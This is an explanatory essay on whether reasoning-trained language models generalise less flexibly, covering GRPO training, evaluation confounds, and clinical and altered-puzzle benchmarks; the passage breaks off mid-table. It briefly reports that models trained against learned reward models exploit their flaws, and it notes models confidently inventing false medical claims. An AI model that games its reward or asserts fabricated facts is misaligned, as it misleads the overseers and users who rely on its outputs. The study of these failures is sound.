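# Do reasoning models generalise less flexibly than the models they are built from?

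## What reasoning models are, and what "flexible" can mean

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1-preview, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1 and published an account of how it trained the model. These systems generally score higher on mathematics, programming and logic problems than language models not trained to reason this way.

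Much of the training signal comes from problems whose answers a computer can check, and these are mostly in a few subjects. DeepSeek used mathematics, code, multiple-choice science questions and logic puzzles. This raises the question of whether the trained model handles altered, unfamiliar or non-mathematical tasks better than the model it was built from, worse, or about the same.

The answer matters for claims about general intelligence. If training on checkable problems also improves performance on everything else, more of it is a plausible route to a generally capable system. If the gains stay close to the training subjects, developers need a new checker and new problems for every field they want to cover. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) says this training holds great promise for any task that a checker can evaluate, but acknowledges that reliable checkers are hard to build for tasks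 such as writing.

### From base model to reasoning model

In the first stage, pretraining, developers train a network on web pages, textbooks, academic papers and computer code to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives.

Developers turn a base model into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on pairs of an instruction and a good response. In the standard recipe, special markers separate the instruction from the response, and only the response counts towards the training loss (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025, *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*). Preference tuning usually comes next. Each instruction has one preferred and one rejected response, and training widens the gap between the probabilities the model assigns to the two.

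Reasoning training can follow these stages, or it can start directly from the base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes examples of both from the Allen Institute for AI, in three kinds of model built from a single base model. Olmo 3 Think was trained on worked reasoning, then on preference pairs, then on automatically checked problems. Olmo 3 Instruct went through the same types of stage with different data, and answers without a thinking text. Olmo 3 RL-Zero skipped the first two stages, so its training on checked problems started from the base model.

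DeepSeek's models branch in a similar way. DeepSeek-V3-Base is the base model, and DeepSeek-V3 is the instruction-tuned model made from it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models that were also built from V3-Base, not from V3.

### One update of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

The training on checked problems is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a term that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. Earlier reinforcement learning for chatbots used a reward model, a second network that estimates how much people would like a response. RLVR replaces that network with a function that gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise. *Tulu 3* used about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with a constraint that a program could test.

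Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for RLVR, first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a convenient example because its training used almost nothing else.

Each update starts with 32 questions. The current model writes 16 answers to each question, each with its own chain of thought. The length limit is 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later. The 16 answers differ because sampling is partly random.

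A program then grades the answers. For a mathematics problem, it compares the final result with a reference and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it runs the code against test cases. Answers that put the reasoning between prescribed tags get a second reward of equal weight, but neither reward measures the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models at this stage because it had found that a model trained against them at large scale tends to exploit their flaws.

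GRPO turns the grades into relative scores, called advantages. For answer $i$ with reward $r_i$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Leave the tag reward aside and suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Had only one answer been correct, it would have got +3.87, and the others −0.26. A rare success therefore pulls harder than a common one. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every advantage is zero and the question teaches the model nothing, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) singles out for tasks that are too easy or too hard. (In practice a tiny constant keeps the division from failing, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes.)

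Finally the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters so as to raise this quantity, averaged over the questions:

$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref})\Big]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the adjusted model, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The total rises when answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely. Once the ratio has moved past a set limit, clipping stops further movement in that direction from raising the total. The last term penalises distance between the adjusted model $\pi_\theta$ and a reference copy $\pi_{ref}$. For R1-Zero that penalty was light ($\beta$ = 0.001), and DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400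 steps, so the model could move far from its starting point over 10,400 steps.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. So when a chain of thought contains mistakes but corrects them and reaches the right number, training reinforces the mistakes along with the corrections.

GRPO uses the group average where its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses an additional network of similar size to estimate how well an answer ought to do. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, notes that GRPO often samples far more answers per prompt, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the other answers in its group. The survey of related work in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes many later variants, some of which change the update rule and others how samples are chosen and reused. Two studies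 of "RLVR" may therefore have used rather different procedures.

### Imitation of worked reasoning

The other way to make a reasoning model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked reasoning. Developers collect problems with complete chains of thought and train the model to reproduce those chains token by token. When another model wrote the chains, this is called distillation.

*DeepSeekMath* describes both SFT and GRPO as changing the probability of certain texts. In SFT, the texts come from a fixed collection and each gets a weight of 1. In GRPO, the model has just written the texts itself, and the weight can be large, small or negative. SFT can therefore show a model a method it would never have produced alone, while GRPO can only reward a method that appears in one of the model's samples. But those samples include plenty of wrong answers that GRPO can make less likely, and the SFT collection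 has none.

It is not obvious in advance which of these should leave a model more adaptable. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero without SFT because it hypothesised that human-written solutions would limit exploration, since they often leave out the checking and rethinking that a model might find useful. But R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so the company brought imitation back for R1. R1 first learned from a few thousand cleaned-up examples, then went through reinforcement learning, another round of SFT on reasoning and other material, and a final stage of reinforcement learning that added learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

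DeepSeek also used R1 to train several smaller models by distillation. These are popular in research because they take little compute to run, and papers routinely and correctly call them reasoning models. However, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B learned by imitation, so a result on it does not automatically carry over to a model that learned by RLVR.

### Four meanings of "flexible"

Researchers who ask whether reasoning models generalise flexibly have measured at least four different things.

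One meaning of "flexible" is transfer, which is improvement on a kind of task that was not in the training. For example, a model trained only on competition mathematics might afterwards answer questions about contract law better than before. If it answers them worse, the transfer is negative.

"Flexible" can also mean able to solve a wide variety of problems over many attempts. If two models each get 200 tries at each of 50 hard problems, the one that solves more of the problems at least once is more flexible by this definition. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

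A third group of studies tests whether a model drops a habit or revises a judgement when the prompt requires it. For example, if researchers change one condition of a well-known riddle so that the famous answer becomes wrong, a flexible model answers the changed riddle correctly. Psychologists use the term Einstellung effect, from the German word for a mental set, for sticking to a familiar method when a problem requires a different one.

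The last meaning is learning an unfamiliar task on the spot, as when a model plays a game without instructions and has to work out the rules from the effects of its moves.

These need not improve or decline together. A model could apply its mathematical skill to physics and still give the stock answer to the altered riddle. It could solve more problems on the first try but fewer within 200 tries, if training had concentrated its answers on a few reliable methods. It could also adapt well within a conversation even if training on mathematics had not made it any better at the subject of that conversation.

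These kinds of flexibility also need different controls. To test transfer, researchers need scores from before and after training on a subject that the training left out, but many data sets are too large or too secret for outsiders to be sure what was left out. To test whether a model can drop a habit, they need to give it the unaltered problem as well as the altered one, since a model that fails both may simply be bad at riddles. Results on learning on the spot depend heavily on the harness (the software around the model, which sets its memory, tools and format), because a model that cannot see its earlier moves will struggle to learn from them.

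### Four comparisons

A claim that reasoning models are more or less flexible also needs a baseline. Four baselines are common, and none of them completely isolates the effect of reasoning training.

In principle, the cleanest comparison is between a reasoning model and its own base model, such as R1-Zero and V3-Base, because the two have the same size and pretraining data. Many model families don't allow this comparison. Ettinger and colleagues note, for example, that Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B has no released base. Even when the base is available, its pretraining data are often secret and may contain benchmark questions without researchers noticing. Ettinger and colleagues cite work in which such contamination made spurious rewards as effective as true ones, and other work in which fixing the prompt template improved scores more than reinforcement learning did. Because of the risk of contamination,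 they removed overlapping material from the training problems of Olmo 3 RL-Zero.

More often, researchers compare a reasoning model with an instruction-tuned sibling, such as R1 with V3. The two models have the same size and pretraining, but all of their later training may differ. V3, for example, had its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 Instruct went through RLVR, as Olmo 3 Think did, and was also trained to give short answers and call external software. A gap between Think and Instruct therefore can't be explained by only one of them having had RLVR.

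DeepSeek's own pipeline shows how much this other post-training can matter. R1-Zero and R1 are both reasoning models built from the same base. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, R1-Zero scored 46.6% and R1 83.3%. On problems from the 2024 Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad, R1-Zero did better, scoring 88.1% to R1's 78.8%. Someone testing only one of these models could therefore reach quite different conclusions about how reasoning training affects instruction-following, depending on which they chose.

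The weakest comparison is between a reasoning model and an older product from the same company, such as OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published the size or training data of either model. The newer model may have been trained on more recent text, be larger or smaller, or have had better preference tuning, and any of these could explain a difference in results. Such a comparison can help a customer choose a product, but on its own it provides little evidence about what caused the difference.

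Finally, some models can answer with thinking on or off. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, also lets the user set how many tokens it spends on thinking. A study can compare the two settings while keeping size, data and weights the same. But both settings use weights that have had reasoning training, so the comparison measures the effect of writing a chain of thought when answering. If the training had made the network itself more rigid, the model would be less flexible in both settings, and the difference between them could be zero.

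The token budget affects all four comparisons. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens where the model it is compared with writes a hundred, and whether that is an unfair advantage or simply part of what the model is remains a matter of judgement. An unequal number of attempts is harder to defend. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, complain that researchers often give the trained model many samples per problem and the base model one or five. When they re-ran published models with the same checker, matched settings and matched data versions, several well-known gaps shrank a lot or vanished. For one small model, STILL-3-1.5B, the published and re-run scores on a 2024 mathematics competition differed by 7.87 percentage points. They warn that some of these differences come from mismatched metrics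 as well as mismatched budgets. This limits what the re-runs can show about any single model but, if anything, it supports their complaint about the field.

Tu and colleagues also found that reasoning models decline to answer far less often. In their test of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered and R1 left only 81. Guessing more can raise a model's score on a benchmark that counts correct answers and does not penalise wrong ones, but it lowers the score on questions that have no answer.

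### The trouble with scoring a base model

Chan and colleagues raise a further problem with the base-model comparison in a position paper from November 2025. They argue that a base model's wrong answer is poor evidence of bad reasoning, because pretraining rewards plausible text rather than correct text. They compare base models to medical classifiers that learned to tell benign tumours from malignant ones. If these classifiers did badly at guessing the sex of older patients, it would be odd to call them biased, since nobody built them for that.

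Chan and colleagues argue that better pretraining data would not fix this, because good textbooks include wrong answers on purpose. A base model given a multiple-choice question may continue with "C" and then explain why C is a common mistake, which is a good continuation of a textbook page. An automatic grader scores only the "C" and records an error, so the grade does not distinguish a wrong answer from text that was not an answer. They call this ambiguity the "instruction-following confound".

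They illustrate the point with an experiment on 13 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Half of the prompts set up a valid inference. For example, a prompt might say that if Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner, and that Ann had lunch, and end with "therefore" for the model to complete. The other half replaced the second premise with "Sam made dinner", which doesn't imply that Ann had lunch. There were 7,600 prompts of each kind, with varied names and activities. Most of the models completed most prompts of both kinds by the same rule. They named the person not mentioned in the second premise, then copied what followed that name in the first. This rule gives a valid conclusion for the first kind of prompt and a fallacy for the second.

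This shows that a pattern unrelated to validity can produce correct-looking conclusions. It is weaker evidence that the confound explains the errors. Chan and colleagues ran no instruction-tuned models on the same prompts, and people also commit this fallacy, known as affirming the consequent, when they are trying to get the answer right. A model that attempted to answer correctly but reasoned badly could have produced the same outputs.

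Chan and colleagues consider the objection that the line between base and instruction-tuned models has blurred, since developers now mix questions with correct answers into pretraining. They reply that such data still do not exclude faulty reasoning, whereas the later stages deliberately select for correct responses. That is a fair distinction, but the line has blurred considerably. The middle stage of Olmo 3's base training intentionally includes instructions and thinking traces, and DeepSeek found many answers by OpenAI's models in the web pages used to train V3-Base. With bases like these, the confound is probably smaller than Chan and colleagues suggest, but the base also no longer clearly shows what a model is like before reasoning training.

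The confound makes base models look worse than they are. When a reasoning model beats its base on a single attempt, part of the gain may be that the reasoning model has learned to answer questions at all. The confound cannot explain cases where a base model matches or beats the reasoning model built from it.

Chan and colleagues recommend that researchers test instruction-tuned models first, but this returns to the sibling comparison, in which the models differ in post-training. A researcher who wants to keep the base model can put a few solved examples in the prompt to show the model that it should answer. Chan and colleagues doubt that this is a reliable control, since the model may copy only the format of the examples. Using the same prompt for both models also puts the reasoning model at a disadvantage, because DeepSeek-AI reports that solved examples consistently lower R1's performance.

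## Clinical tests of revising a judgement

Doctors revise their opinions as test results come in, and medical schools have an exam that measures how well trainees do this. In early 2025 the reasoning model o1-preview scored lower on that exam than GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training. Reasoning models have since done well on another kind of medical test, which uses trick questions to which the stock answer is wrong.

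### How a script concordance item works

Teachers in the health professions use the script concordance test for situations in which competent doctors can disagree. Each item gives a short case, a diagnosis or action that the doctor has in mind, and one new fact. The test-taker rates how the new fact changes the standing of that diagnosis or action, on a scale from −2 to +2. (The "scripts" are the networks of knowledge about illnesses that, according to one theory, a doctor calls up on meeting a patient.)

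*Script Concordance Tests*, a guide for people who write them (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008), discusses an item about an elderly patient with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the lungs. The doctor is considering a CT scan to confirm the clot or rule it out, then learns that the patient's kidneys have been slightly impaired before. The scan uses a contrast medium that can damage the kidneys. The test-taker rates the scan from −2, strongly contraindicated, to +2, strongly indicated. A 0 means that the new fact changes nothing, which would be the right answer if the doctor had learned only that the patient once broke a toe.

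There is no answer key in the usual sense. Between 10 and 20 experienced doctors take the test separately, and their votes set the credit for each answer:

$$\text{credit} = \frac{\text{panel members who chose this answer}}{\text{panel members who chose the most popular answer}}$$

Suppose 18 doctors rate the scan, and nine choose −1, six choose 0 and three choose +1. A test-taker who chooses −1 gets 1 point. Choosing 0 gets 6/9 of a point, or 0.67, and choosing +1 gets 3/9, or 0.33. Choosing −2 or +2 gets nothing. The final score is the average number of points per question, as a percentage.

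Even specialists score well below 100% under this rule, because they don't always give the majority answer. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) reported average scores of 51.6 for medical students, 71.2 for residents (doctors in specialist training) and 76.7 for specialists. These figures come from one specialty and shouldn't be used as a pass mark for other versions of the test, but they suggest that a score in the sixties is closer to expert level than it looks.

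The rule also penalises exaggeration heavily. In the example, someone who answers −2 gets nothing, even though half the panel agrees that the kidney problem counts against the scan. Someone who thinks it counts in favour of the scan gets a third of a point. So a score depends partly on medical judgement and partly on how readily a test-taker chooses the ends of the scale. Fournier and colleagues acknowledge that how best to score these tests is still debated.

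### The early reversal

In their February 2025 preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, McCoy and colleagues tested language models on 750 such questions from 10 datasets, which covered several countries and specialties. Nine of the datasets were previously unreleased, which lowers the risk that the models had seen the answers in training. They compared the models' results with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists).

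GPT-4o scored highest of the four models, at 63.6%, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (58.8%), o1-preview (58.5%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (54.4%). McCoy and colleagues called it surprising that o1-preview, the only reasoning model, scored below GPT-4o, since the two compare differently on other medical benchmarks.

The journal version came out in *NEJM AI* later in 2025 and covered ten models. PcMED Project's summary for clinicians, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, gives five of the scores. The highest was 67.8%, from o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model. GPT-4o scored 63.9%, o1-preview 58.2%, DeepSeek-R1 55.5% and Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%.

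The early reversal therefore appeared again between the two models that had first shown it, and by a similar margin. It did not hold for every reasoning model, because o3 now had the top score. The other three reasoning models trailed GPT-4o by between 5.7 and 11.8 points.

PcMED Project reports a margin of 1.2 to 1.4 points for each score. It calls these margins standard deviations, but their size is consistent with the standard error of an average over 750 questions. If they are standard errors and the scores are independent, o3 leads GPT-4o by a little over two standard errors, while R1 trails it by more than four. The evidence that some reasoning models do worse than GPT-4o on this test is therefore stronger than the evidence that o3 does better.

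It is unclear whether reasoning training is responsible. o3 and o1-preview are both reasoning models from the same company, yet their scores differ by 9.6 points. That gap is wider than the one between o1-preview and GPT-4o, so something other than the presence of reasoning training must be able to change the score substantially. The comparison of o1-preview with GPT-4o is also weak because it sets a new product against an older one. Comparing R1 with its sibling V3 would be a closer match, but V3 is not among the five models in PcMED Project's summary.

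### Facts that should change nothing

About 30% of the questions contained a new fact that was irrelevant, so the best answer was 0. According to *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, an interview with McCoy in the student newspaper The Gateway, human clinicians recognised and ignored these irrelevant facts, while the models treated them as significant 90% of the time. McCoy added that the failing was worst in "the more modern, powerful reasoning models". Pittman, in *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician*, quotes the journal paper's finding that reasoning-tuned models "underused the 0 response". These models also chose the extreme ratings too often.

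According to Fournier and colleagues, choosing 0 means asserting that a piece of information has no bearing on the case, which novices find difficult. They warn that it is not an option for people who have no opinion.

The 90% figure can't apply in full to every model if those wrong answers earned nothing. A model that scored zero on 90% of the red herrings would lose 27% of the test's marks and could score at most 73%. To reach 67.8%, o3 would then have needed almost perfect agreement with the panels on everything else. More likely, o3 was misled by fewer red herrings, or its wrong answers on them earned partial credit because some panel members had made the same choice.

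McCoy attributes the over-reading partly to tuning. Developers train models to give confident and helpful replies, and a helpful reply to a new fact tends to use it. ICT&Health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* (2025) reports that the models tried to justify the irrelevant detail and produced confident but incorrect reasoning. McCoy also told The Gateway that models match symptoms to diagnoses and often lack enough of a world model to infer what their training did not cover.

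These explanations may be right about language models in general, but they don't account for the difference between o1-preview and GPT-4o, because GPT-4o had also been tuned to be helpful. That difference needs an explanation specific to reasoning models. The University of Alberta's *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025) says that some recent improvements meant to help models reason have made the overconfidence worse. PcMED Project suggests that training a model to explain its thinking step by step might make it less flexible when a medical situation is uncertain.

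Reasoning training could plausibly cause this. Mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions usually state little beyond what is needed to solve them. A model rewarded for solving such problems could learn to assume that every stated fact is there for a reason, and a long chain of thought gives it plenty of room to find one. But o3 also went through reasoning training and got the best score, so if the mechanism is real, developers can evidently offset it.

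Some of the deficit may simply come from choosing ratings that are too extreme. A model that answers +2 whenever the panel says +1 gets the direction right but still loses most of its marks. Rescoring the answers for direction alone (less likely, unchanged, more likely) would separate exaggeration from misjudgement. It would not improve the models' scores on the red herrings, where any change is a mistake.

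All of these scores are for models from 2024 and the first half of 2025. They are evidence about early reasoning models, and the jump in scores from o1-preview to o3 is a good reason not to assume they apply to the models of late 2026.

### A brain bleed without a brain

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of 100 multiple-choice questions called mARC (medical abstraction and reasoning corpus). Unlike script concordance questions, which were written for people, these were written to catch language models out. Kim and colleagues built them around the Einstellung effect, the tendency to stick to a familiar method, which psychologists have studied in people since at least the 1940s. They suspected that language models would be prone to it because the models learn to predict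 the text that usually comes next.

One question describes a patient who is less alert than usual and takes an anticoagulant, a drug that slows blood clotting. In medical texts, doctors very often suspect a brain bleed in such a patient, and the usual next step is a CT scan of the head. But this patient also has anencephaly, which in the question means the patient has no brain. The answer options include doing the scan and obtaining more clinical information.

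The follow-up paper, Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, sets out the logic. Two pieces of background knowledge are enough:

$$\text{BrainBleed}(x) \rightarrow \text{BrainPresent}(x)$$

$$\text{Anencephaly}(x) \rightarrow \neg\,\text{BrainPresent}(x)$$

The patient has anencephaly, so by the second rule there is no brain. By the first rule, a brain bleed requires a brain, so there is no bleed. The drowsiness must have another cause, and the right answer is to ask for more information. A test-taker who orders the scan has followed the habit of assuming that a patient on an anticoagulant has a bleed and needs a scan, even though anencephaly rules out the bleed.

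Other questions put a laboratory value just past a familiar cut-off and then explain why the cut-off doesn't apply to this patient. Still others describe a case in which the reflex treatment is tempting but basic information is missing. In one of these, the blood pressure was measured on a limb that can't give a reliable reading. OpenAI's o1 proposed rechecking it on the patient's forehead and falsely claimed that special cuffs exist for this. R1 made a similar mistake, and its chain of thought contained the same false claim.

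Kim and colleagues kept a question only if at least two of three physicians thought a medical graduate could reasonably answer it, so a lack of medical knowledge should explain few of the errors. The researchers acknowledge that the cases are very unlikely to occur in practice.

Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models were R1 at 52%, V3 at 50%, Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50% and o1 at 48%. R1 and V3 are the most relevant comparison because they share a base model. Their scores differ by two points, and each has a standard error of about five points because the test had only 100 questions. The test showed no effect of reasoning training in either direction, though it could have missed a moderate one. Kim and colleagues also prompted every model to reason step by step, so V3 wrote out some reasoning too, which may have narrowed the gap.

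### The follow-up with newer models

Shidara and colleagues ran the same 100 questions on later models in January 2026, with much better results. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 75%, compared with 66% for the physicians. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4-Fast-Reasoning were statistically indistinguishable from the physicians. The advanced reasoning models did better than both their non-reasoning counterparts and weaker reasoning models such as o1. On the blood pressure question, GPT-5.1 identified the reading as unreliable and based its treatment recommendation on the patient's other signs.

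The improvement is too large to be noise, but its cause is less clear because this is again mostly a comparison of newer products with older ones. R1 and V3, still the closest thing to a matched pair, scored about the same. Early reasoning models such as o1 fell into these traps about as often as the best ordinary models of their time, so simply having had reasoning training does not explain why later ones did better. The cause may have been much more of the same training, or something else.

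Kim and colleagues had put the questions online, so some of the newer models may have been trained on them. Shidara and colleagues do not report checking for this.

The headline number is also less precise than it looks. Shidara and colleagues give a 95% interval of 73.8% to 76.3% for Claude Opus 4.1. They ran each of the 100 questions 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days between runs, and an interval that narrow can only describe how much the score varies when the model answers the same questions again. For a new set of 100 trick questions, the uncertainty would be closer to eight or nine points either way. The physicians' interval is 55% to 75%. The physicians also had two hours for the whole test, or 72 seconds per question, while the reasoning models ran at their highest effort setting.

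Both papers single out the 20 questions that at least three of the five physicians got wrong. The physicians scored 36% on these and 73% on the rest. Claude Opus 4.1 was reliably right on 55% of the 20 and reliably wrong on 25%. Shidara and colleagues take this as a sign that models may be less susceptible than people to the Einstellung effect. But the physicians' own mistakes determined which questions went into this set, so their score on it was bound to be low. A fair comparison would need to choose the hard questions with one group of physicians and test a second group on them.

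Kim and colleagues had used the same 20 questions to argue that the test is sound. They expected models to waver between answers if the questions were ambiguous or wrongly marked, but R1 was consistently right or consistently wrong on 85% of them. That consistency is evidence against ambiguity but not against a wrong answer key, because good models and good doctors would both confidently "fail" a question with the wrong option marked correct. Kim and colleagues also read through the eight questions that both R1 and the physicians missed and found no systematic flaw, which is better evidence than the statistical argument.

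The larger weakness of mARC is that it has no unaltered questions as a control, so a model that orders the head scan may just be poor at reading clinical cases. Kim and colleagues concede that expert review doesn't establish that the questions measure the Einstellung effect. Just over half of the questions include seeking more information as an option. If that option is usually right where it appears, a model that has become more cautious in general would score higher without getting better at noticing decisive facts.

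### Taking away the right answer

Bedi and colleagues (2025), in *JAMA Network Open*, used a design that includes the missing control. They took medical multiple-choice questions and replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers", which leaves the case and the medicine unchanged. A model that works out the right answer will not find it in the list and will choose the new option, whereas a model that relies on which answers usually accompany which symptoms will tend to choose a familiar wrong one.

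Each model answered both versions, so its loss of accuracy is some evidence of how much it depends on the familiar format. The two reasoning models lost much less than GPT-4o. R1 lost 8.8 percentage points and o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, lost 16.2, while GPT-4o lost 36.8.

This is the clearest medical result in favour of reasoning models, though it tests a specific skill. A model only has to recognise the right answer when it is in the list, but must reject every remaining option when it is not. A long chain of thought is well suited to going through options one at a time, so the result may owe more to the extra text written during the test than to a lasting change in the network. The models are again not a matched pair, since R1 was not built from GPT-4o. Still, the 28-point gap between them is large, and because each model is also compared with itself, the gap can't be explained simply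 by one having more medical knowledge.

### Diagnosis from incomplete information

In a study published in April 2026, also in *JAMA Network Open*, Rao and colleagues tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 standard cases. They asked about each stage of a case in turn, from the first list of possible diagnoses to tests, final diagnosis and treatment. *LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks*, a report on the study, says that reasoning models did better than the others but that the gains were incremental.

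The models were by far the weakest at the early stage. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports failure rates above 80% for listing possible diagnoses and below 40% for the final diagnosis. According to epocrates' *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, despite strong final answers* (2026), the models tended to settle on a single answer too early. This is a kind of inflexibility. Reasoning training had evidently reduced it only a little, and the difference between the groups may not reflect training at all.

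The study's summary score needs some care. Rao and colleagues plot a model's accuracy in five areas as the corners of a five-sided figure and take its area as a share of the maximum. If the axes are evenly spaced, that share is

$$\frac{r_1r_2 + r_2r_3 + r_3r_4 + r_4r_5 + r_5r_1}{5}$$

where each $r$ is the accuracy in one area. A model with 90% in every area would thus score 81%, because the formula multiplies accuracies together. Peter Attia MD's *Clinical performance of AI models* reports accuracies of 81% to 90% and summary scores of 64% to 78%. Most of the apparent drop comes from the multiplication. And with accuracies that high, the failure rates above 80% make sense only if an answer that is mostly right can still count as a failure. They don't mean that the models got four fifths of the material wrong.

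The model o1-preview, which had done badly on script concordance, did well in a 2026 study in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues. In one experiment it chose the correct next test in 87.5% of cases and an unhelpful one in 1.5%. In another, on real emergency department patients, it scored 67% at triage, when little information was available, while two attending physicians scored 50% to 55%.

allenlimd's *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique of the study, points out that the gap was no longer statistically significant by the time of admission, when everyone had the full work-up. The emergency experiment is also the only one of the six with a head-to-head comparison. In the other five, the physicians' scores came from earlier publications, with different cases and different graders. The critique argues as well that the marking rewards long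 lists of possible diagnoses, which a language model produces easily.

These are fair objections to the claim that o1-preview outperforms doctors, but they matter less for the question of flexibility. Even on a sceptical reading, a model that picks the right next test seven times in eight has plenty of clinical knowledge, so a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain its low script concordance score. It more likely had trouble judging how much weight to give each new fact, or using the scale.

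### Two opposite mistakes

The script concordance and mARC results may be consistent, although they appear to conflict. A model that gives heavy weight to every stated fact would do badly on red herrings, where the new fact should not change the diagnosis, and well on the anencephaly question, where a single fact should overturn the obvious diagnosis.

R1's scores fit this pattern. It scored 8.4 points below GPT-4o on script concordance. On mARC it came first with 52%, while GPT-4o scored no higher than 48%, and in the experiment by Bedi and colleagues its score fell far less than GPT-4o's. The pattern is only a conjecture, because the three research groups used different questions and scoring rules. The mARC gap between the two models is also small enough to be due to chance.

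If this is right, the models' error on script concordance tests was to revise their judgements too readily and by too much. "Less flexible" describes that error poorly, because it is nearly the opposite of being stuck in a habit. A doctor would still want to avoid it, but it needs a different remedy than rigidity does.

None of these studies isolates reasoning training well enough to show that it caused either mistake. A better test would give R1 and V3 the same script concordance questions and separately score the ones that add an irrelevant fact. If R1 changed its ratings on those questions more than V3 did, DeepSeek's additional training would be the likely reason, though V3's own post-training could also contribute to the difference. Running a newer model with thinking on and off would then show how much of the over-reading comes from writing the chain of thought.

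## Unusual instructions, hidden rules and unanswerable questions

Researchers outside medicine have also tested what models do when a practised method gives the wrong answer, using altered maths problems, odd formatting demands, games with unstated rules, and unanswerable questions. A model can fail such a test because it misses the unusual condition, or because it identifies the condition but answers as if it weren't there. The second failure is closer to what people usually mean by inflexibility, and some of these researchers have tried to distinguish it from the first.

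### Familiar problems with one condition changed

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, built 164 problems that resemble well-known ones but need a different solution. There are 84 altered competition maths problems and 80 variants of ten classic puzzles. In one of the classic puzzles, Fibonacci's rabbits, the number of pairs grows as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. In the altered version, the first pair is permanently infertile, so the number stays at one. A reasoning model dismissed that reading as trivial in its chain of thought, changed "permanently" to "temporarily", and went back to the usual sequence.

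One of the maths problems asks for the smallest value of $x^4 + 4y^2 + 4z^4$, where the three numbers are positive and $xyz = 2$, and adds that $x = 1$. Without the addition, a standard inequality between arithmetic and geometric means solves it in one line:

$$x^4 + 2y^2 + 2y^2 + 4z^4 \;\ge\; 4\sqrt[4]{16\,x^4y^4z^4} = 8xyz = 16$$

The expression equals 16 only when $x = \sqrt{2}$, which the added condition rules out. With $x = 1$ we have $y = 2/z$, and the expression becomes $1 + 16/z^2 + 4z^4$. Its minimum, at $z^6 = 2$, is $1 + 12 \cdot 2^{2/3}$, or about 20.05. Someone who applies the practised method and answers 16 has left out the added condition.

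Each model answered each problem 16 times, always with a prompt to reason step by step. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then read the first 15 paragraphs of each response and judged whether they reflected the problem's conditions. Jang and colleagues report accuracy over all runs and also accuracy over only the runs that passed this check, which they call p-pass@1. These are their results for the puzzles, in per cent:

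| Pair (without / with long reasoning) | Correct, all runs | Took in the conditions | Correct, where taken in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off / on | 67.7 / 37.2 | 84.2 / 96.3 | 74.3 / 38.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on | 73.3 / 52.8 | 89.3 / 79.7 | 80.0 / 65.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 54.0 / 50.6 | 80.0 / 97.3 | 66.2 / 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off / on | 65.9 / 65.6 | 94.1 / 94.1 | 70.1 / 69.4 |
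| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct / QwQ-32B | 30.2 / 38.4 | 73.0 / 97.7 | 40.9 / 39.1 |

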